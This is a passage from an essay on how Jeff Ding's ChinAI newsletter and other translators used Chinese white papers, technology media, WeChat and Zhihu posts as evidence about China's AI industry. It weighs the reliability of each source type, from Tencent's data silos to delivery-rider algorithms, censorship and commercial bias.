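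Xu's essay in issue 134 has a different limitation, which is that it recommends a strategy without measuring progress. He wanted China to build up its network hubs through breakthroughs in chips, operating systems, quantum communications and satellite navigation. Ding's must-read link in ChinAI that week, Suny Li's analysis of the chip supply chain, provides some of this measurement. Li listed the ten leading suppliers of reusable chip designs, and the only one from mainland China had 1.8 percent of the market.

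Promotional documents were the hardest to interpret. For *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang* (issue 11), Ding translated articles about two companies that wanted to do business in the region. Megvii had made "a big splash" at a security and anti-terrorism equipment fair in Urumqi in August 2017, where the regional police hosted a forum on AI and video data. The company was now "apparently" an official technical supporter of a police video laboratory. In the other article, a director of the chip company Bitmain stressed Xinjiang's geopolitical importance. Both articles contained the official phrase "long-term peace and stability" (长治久安).

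Ding wrote that it was "hard to tell what happens at trade shows" like this one and referred readers to Privacy International, a campaign group that attends such fairs. The articles do show that the companies were happy to advertise their role in policing Xinjiang, in the government's own language. This matters because Chinese writers could not openly discuss the ethics of that role. The articles don't show how much equipment Megvii had supplied or how well it worked. Finding that out takes reporters or researchers on the ground, or procurement records.

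### ChinAI and the institutional translators

By 2019, ChinAI was no longer the only place to read such documents in English. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), published that February, contains long excerpts from a CAICT white paper. CAICT described the Chinese AI industry as "heavy on applications, light on foundations" and wanted to end the foreign "stranglehold" on basic technology. Ding made a similar argument about foundations in his testimony four months later.

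In the excerpts, CAICT urged countries to avoid an AI arms race and proposed a privacy law drawing on the European Union's. It also listed censorship and the monitoring of public opinion among AI's useful applications. A translator could have made CAICT look either liberal or sinister by choosing only one of these passages.

The document's title is hard to translate because the Chinese word 安全 covers both security and safety, and CAICT used it for risks ranging from hacking to unemployment. DigiChina called the document an "AI Security White Paper". When Ding featured a later report from the same think tank, in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he used both words.

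CSET translated complete documents, such as the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which CAICT and a research arm of the online retailer JD published in Chinese on July 9, 2021. CSET published its English translation on August 25. CAICT and JD recommended more legislation, commercial insurance against AI risks and caution in research on artificial general intelligence. They also recommended federated learning, which trains a model on data from many places without gathering the data together. Ding told McKinsey Global Institute that JD had invested heavily in this technique, so JD had an interest in recommending it.

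Sheehan found that the white paper's five principles matched a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly. Similar principles are weak evidence of similar practice, and he did not expect foreign ideas about AI ethics to stop the worst abuses. He was more impressed that CAICT had begun testing companies' AI products that April, though he expected the early tests to be crude. Unusually for a white paper, its recommendation was backed by a working programme, which he could cite as separate evidence.

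CSET was not always so quick. CSET (2023) lists seven notable white papers with the dates of the Chinese and English versions. The median delay was about ten weeks, but a paper on AI software frameworks took 15 months. The 2018 standardization paper took more than two years, partly because CSET did not exist until 2019. Ding's excerpts from it came out almost two years before CSET's translation. They still took five months, so his advantage came more from starting early and being willing to publish part of a document than from working fast.

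CSET introduces each translation with a short summary and a description of the institution behind it, but Ding also told readers what he found odd or doubtful, such as the companies missing from the biometrics paper.

CSET was better at editing. For CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018), it named a professional translation company and an in-house editor, and it translated the appendices, which list standards and give examples of how companies used AI. For the trustworthy-AI paper, it also supplied an archived copy of the Chinese text so that readers can still check the translation if the original disappears. DigiChina's published version of Tan's lecture similarly benefits from editing, with notes in brackets where he had misnamed a European institution or departed from an American agency's terminology.

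Ding's biometrics translation is rougher. It gives only a link to CESI's website and, after the white paper, ends with some "random notes" from a 2006 presentation on the same industry. In a footnote naming the firm that supplied the market figures, Ding left himself a reminder to tell CSET's translation team about the firm's other reports.

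## Technology media, WeChat accounts and Zhihu

Official papers seldom describe what happens inside a particular company, so Ding relied on China's technology press for that. In his first-year review, he named Xinzhiyuan, Leiphone and Jiqizhixin as outlets he had often translated. He also drew on Huxiu. He thought many Chinese outlets were outpacing their Western counterparts in both content and scale.

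The four are quite different:

- Xinzhiyuan, or AI Era, mixes repackaged Western stories with explanations of new research. Yang Jing, a researcher at the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, founded it in 2015.
- Jiqizhixin, known in English as Synced, also dates from 2015 and follows machine-learning research closely. It has an offshoot, Jiqizhineng, that publishes long articles on AI in industry.
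- Leiphone covers the technology business. Ding loosely compared it to *MIT Technology Review*.
- Huxiu is a platform for news and opinion pieces on science and technology.

The descriptions of the first two come from *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, a later guide by ChinaTalk, another newsletter on Chinese technology. ChinaTalk recommends Xinzhiyuan for keeping up with the news but notes that it does little original reporting. Translating a Chinese article that retells an American one adds little to what English readers already have.

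### How articles circulate

Many Chinese readers find such articles on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Anyone can open a public account there and publish to followers, who pass articles on to friends. Ministries, companies, newspapers and independent writers, known as self-media, all have accounts, so think tank articles and light entertainment can appear in the same feed.

Ding translated one of the jokes in June 2021, in ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*. The author was a humour blogger with more than 30 million followers on Weibo, and the WeChat version had over 100,000 views. One picture showed a street display, apparently meant to shame jaywalkers, that had flagged a face in a bus advertisement as a suspected lawbreaker. In another, a school's facial-recognition system had labelled a dog a "stranger".

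View counts helped Ding judge whether an article had reached ordinary readers, which he could rarely tell for a white paper. View counts don't measure accuracy, and the comments don't always help either, because WeChat often restricts them.

Zhihu, a question-and-answer website like Quora, has more room for argument. Users vote answers up or down and can invite particular people to reply. It had more than 81 million monthly users in 2025, according to The Star's *Zhihu, a Quora-like Q&A platform, bets on AI search* (2025). ChinaTalk says the site has declined since the 2010s, when it hosted liberal debate, but that scholars and engineers still use it. ChinaTalk's article on the chatbot Kimi relied heavily on Zhihu posts by engineers at Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer.

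In spring 2021, issue 141 presented Ding's notes on a Zhihu thread about the origins of PanGu, a Chinese language model larger than OpenAI's GPT-3. Such threads can attract people who worked on a system. But readers vote for the answers they like, and Zhihu's readers are not typical of China's population. In December 2020, 78.7 percent of its monthly users were under 30 and more than half lived in the top two tiers of cities, according to China Innovation Watch.

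### Inside the technology giants

Ding most wanted to correct the claim that China's big technology companies had caught up with America's. Feldman (2017) wrote in *Chinese Firms Racing to the Front of the AI Revolution* that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were quickly catching up with their American rivals and "in some cases, surpassing" them. By July 2019, it was conventional wisdom that China was close to leading the world, according to Vanian (2019) in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*.

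In the newsletter's first year, Ding translated an essay by Li Guofei, whom he described as a widely respected thinker among Chinese investors. Li, who had interviewed Tencent insiders for the essay, reported that the company's algorithms "still give a very imprecise profile of users" because customer data was scattered among departments that treated it as their "private property". Even WeChat's advertising algorithms belonged to a different department with no access to the WeChat team's data. Li wrote that "pitifully few" engineers worked solely on improving algorithms.

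Insiders would know about such problems at first hand, but they would also have their own grievances against other departments. "Pitifully few" is an opinion, and Ding's summary does not give the actual number. Tencent's management did confirm the main point. The South China Morning Post's *Tencent seeks to kill silo culture that gave it WeChat* reports that executives told employees the company's silo culture would have to change if it was to succeed in AI and cloud computing. *腾讯企业微信*, a business-school case study by Ren and Zhai (2021), describes how Tencent reorganised its seven business groups into six in October 2018.

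Li's essay is good evidence about Tencent in 2018. It also weakens Kai-Fu Lee's point about abundant data, since a company cannot benefit from data its engineers are not allowed to use. It does not show that Baidu or Alibaba had the same problem, or that Tencent's researchers were weak.

The Huxiu article was a broader critique. Its author argued that "Only Baidu and Huawei are Really Doing AI" and that the four giants (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei) had promoted a top-heavy industry, in which few companies made the chips and deep-learning frameworks that everything else depended on. A framework is the software engineers use to build and train neural networks.

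The author could have learned much of this without informants, because companies advertise their chips and frameworks. Official sources supported the same conclusion. Ding mentioned in Tech Buzz China's *China AI with Jeff Ding* (2020) that he had translated a white paper that put the American share of open-source software development at 66 percent and treated this as a key Chinese weakness.

The title, however, depends on a strict definition of "doing AI", under which a company that builds excellent AI products on someone else's framework is not doing AI. Lee thought the contest had moved on to applications, so he could have accepted every fact in the article and still expected China to do well. Li's essay is harder for Lee to answer, because targeted advertising is an application and Tencent had every reason to be good at it.

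Ding returned to the technology giants in early 2021 with the ChinAI issue *Alibaba's AI Lab Fizzles Out*. An Alibaba employee had written on Maimai, a Chinese rival to LinkedIn, that the company's AI labs had "already fizzled out" and that it had deleted their web pages. The post became the most popular on the site. Aitechtalk, a platform that reports on AI companies and research, followed up with an article that almost 60,000 people had read by the time Ding wrote, including seven of his WeChat friends.

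Alibaba replied that it had merged the labs into its cloud business and would keep increasing its investment in AI research. Ding wondered whether this was the corporate version of resigning "to spend more time with family". Both accounts may be true, since a company can close a lab by merging it. One employee's rumour could not show how many researchers had left or what the others were doing.

The article only weakly supports Ding's introduction, which presented the story as further proof that Western observers overrate Chinese AI. The article's author considered such failures normal, citing DeepMind's annual losses and the disappointing sale of Element AI, a Canadian start-up. If laboratories everywhere struggle to turn research into products, the end of one in China is poor evidence of how China compares with other countries.

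### Knives, blacklists and delivery riders

Some of the most useful articles were not about famous companies. Ding liked to talk about "unsexy AI", and his favorite example was a long Jiqizhineng article about knife factories. Inspecting knives for defects took 20 to 30 percent of a production line's labour. Shuzhilian, a company in Chengdu, wanted to use computer vision to find the type, location and size of each defect.

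Ding told the McKinsey Global Institute that leading Chinese manufacturers had a defect rate of about 1 percent, while the rate for similar products in Germany, South Korea and Switzerland could be as low as 0.2 or 0.3 percent. The comparison came from the head of a small start-up, who had an interest in making the problem look serious, so the exact figures call for caution. Still, the article explained why a factory owner might pay for AI, which a white paper calling for intelligent manufacturing does not. Ding also noticed that the start-up's head was comparing China with other manufacturing countries, but not with the United States.

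Ding described the two newspaper articles in issue 61, about the teacher whom the authorities had blacklisted, as "notably tech-free". They contained nothing about "using a bajillion parameters" to calculate anything, though many foreigners imagined social credit as a vast computer system that scored every citizen. Two articles about one case can't establish how a national programme works. Shazeda Ahmed, one of the specialists who checked the issue, gave better evidence. She had seen a few vague official references to using AI and big data in the credit system, but the applications she had found so far were "limited and fragmented".

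Genia Kostka's survey, which Ding added to the issue later, helps explain the confusion. More than 80 percent of respondents used a commercial credit scheme, while only 7 percent reported taking part in one run by a local government. A foreign reporter who heard that most Chinese people online had a "social credit" account could easily mistake a company's loyalty scheme for state surveillance.

Algorithms mattered far more in food delivery. On September 8, 2020, the magazine *Renwu* ("People") published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", which a team of unnamed journalists had researched for six months. Chuang (2020), a left-wing journal on China, translated the whole report into English. Meituan and Ele.me controlled almost 98 percent of the market, and their software assigned orders and set the delivery deadlines. As the companies competed, riders often found the deadlines impossible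 to meet, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). Most riders were rural migrants without insurance or proper legal protection.

RADII's *A Painful Read* noted that the *Renwu* report was among the most shared articles on WeChat that day. On Weibo, people opened the original link 3.16 million times. Official papers of the period discussed fairness in general terms, while *Renwu* described what an algorithm was doing to delivery riders at work, of whom China had about seven million. The Carnegie Endowment connects the resulting outcry to China's later rules on recommendation algorithms. The magazine belonged to a state-owned publisher, so the report did not come from outside the official media.

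### What the Chinese public thinks

Ding also looked to the Chinese press for evidence against the idea that Chinese people do not care about privacy. He translated reports from the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*'s Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center, which had assessed the privacy policies of 1,550 websites and apps. Ding told McKinsey Global Institute that Nandu had surveyed "thousands of Chinese adults" and that an "extreme majority" opposed sharing facial data and saw AI as a significant threat to privacy. These descriptions are too vague to compare with other surveys, and a newspaper's readers may worry about privacy more than most people do.

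A four-country survey by Kostka and colleagues gives firmer support. Only 17 percent of Chinese respondents backed private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 30 percent of Americans. On AI in general, however, only 9 percent of Chinese respondents to the 2019 World Risk Poll thought that intelligent machines would mostly cause harm over the next 20 years. The poll included more than 3,700 face-to-face interviews in China.

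In the issue with the humour blogger's jokes, Ding responded to Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who had contrasted Chinese optimism about AI with American fear while admitting that he had never been to China. Ding pointed out that the World Risk Poll had left out Xinjiang and Tibet and that about 20 percent of the Chinese sample had answered "don't know". He concluded that he did not know which public was more optimistic. The jokes could not settle the question either, but they showed that mockery of AI, including police cameras, was popular in China and that censors had let it through.

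### Censorship and money

The *Renwu* report went viral but was partly censored, according to RealTime Mandarin, a newsletter for people learning Chinese. Censorship can also tighten. In April 2026 a Chinese magazine's video unit released a short documentary on delivery riders in Beijing, and the authorities had it taken down across the Chinese internet, Yu reports in *Running for Survival*. A translator who saw only what remained online might have concluded that people had lost interest in the subject.

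Cuts inside an article are harder to notice. The business outlet 36Kr translated a ChinaTalk article on AI companions into Chinese and dropped the section that linked the government's regulation of AI boyfriends to its worries about low birth rates. It also changed "inside the Great Firewall" to "inside the Great Wall", which removed the reference to China's system of internet controls. Zilan Qian could spot the changes because she had written the original, but readers of a Chinese article normally have nothing to compare it with.

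Commercial interest biases the technology press towards enthusiasm, whereas Ding is sceptical. In January 2022 Jiqizhineng published an article about AInnovation, a company selling AI to factories, which was preparing to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Lee chaired AInnovation, and his investment firm was its largest shareholder. The article, *Analyzing the first AI + manufacturing stock* (Wu, 2022), relied heavily on AInnovation's prospectus and called the company's efficiency "excellent".

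Wu wrote that the company's adjusted losses had "gradually narrowed". By the figures in the article, they rose from 45 million yuan in 2018 to 160 million in 2019, then fell to 144 million in 2020 and 81 million in the first nine months of 2021. Losses had narrowed since 2019 but were still larger than in the company's first year. The improvement was clearer relative to revenue, which had grown much faster. Customers were also taking longer to pay, an average of 137 days compared with 76 in 2018, which Wu explained as normal for manufacturing. Ding's full translation includes all the numbers, so careful readers can correct Wu's account, though anyone skimming would come away with the company's version.

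Wu was much more revealing in an article on the facial-recognition company CloudWalk. The article, which Ding translated in 2020 in ChinAI's *Cloudwalk*, traced much of a 1.8 billion yuan investment to government funds, including the China Internet Investment Fund, which the country's internet regulator and finance ministry had set up. A reporter who writes favorably about a company's prospects may still be reliable on who owns it. Ding used the article to show that companies in China's "national team" for AI differ in how much they depend on the state.

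Pseudonyms make it harder to judge a writer's interests. In 2019 Huxiu ran an essay on Tencent's social responsibility by a writer called "Angel non-investor", and TechNode (2019) published part of it in English. The name implies that the author had no stake in the companies discussed, but readers had to take that on trust.

### Chinese writers in disagreement

The best reason to translate these outlets, despite the many reasons for doubt, is that their writers disagree with one another in public. In 2018 the American company Xilinx bought DeePhi, one of China's leading AI chip start-ups. Ding presented two Chinese articles on the deal in *The Acquisition of a Chinese AI Chip Startup*. A writer for the news site Guancha reported that Chinese internet users were "filled with indignation", but argued that the government had been right to allow the sale because DeePhi had built its products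 on Xilinx's chips from the start and China had other chip companies.

The other article, from a stock-market news agency, had the headline "DeePhi 'Selling its Body'", and Ding noted that the phrase could also mean prostitution. The article soberly listed the industry's troubles. Hundreds of start-ups were dividing up too little talent and money, while foreign companies had nearly monopolised the main types of chip. Ding told his readers that he disagreed with the Guancha writer about how much DeePhi mattered. The issue gave readers reason to doubt that there was a single Chinese view of the sale.

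The top-rated comment on the article about Alibaba's lab contrasted the company's insistence on marketable research with Huawei's willingness to fund work for 2035 and beyond. Another reader wrote that China's most advanced AI all went into targeted sales and charging some customers more than others. These comments show that informed Chinese readers were prepared to believe unflattering things about one of their country's most successful companies, but they don't prove anything about its technology.

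Later events have supported only some of this scepticism. Li's doubts about Tencent still looked justified in December 2025, when the company was again reorganising. It made Vinces Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist and put him in charge of new departments for AI infrastructure and language models, according to Caixin Global (2026). But Chinese models have since come within months of the leading American ones, and Amazon's cloud service now offers two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Qwen. Qwen comes from Alibaba, which the Huxiu writer did not count as really doing AI and whose lab had supposedly fizzled out. Readers who relied on those translations would have badly underestimated Alibaba. Ding has since put more weight on a different argument, that China's weakness lies in spreading AI through its economy. He explained the reasoning to McKinsey Global Institute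 in early 2021, saying that factories took decades to benefit from electricity because they had to be laid out afresh around it. The argument could hold even if Chinese models are strong, but recent evidence for it is mixed. An article ChinAI previewed in 2025 reported that Chinese managers were not getting the productivity gains they had been promised from AI, and Ding's summary added that American managers weren't either.
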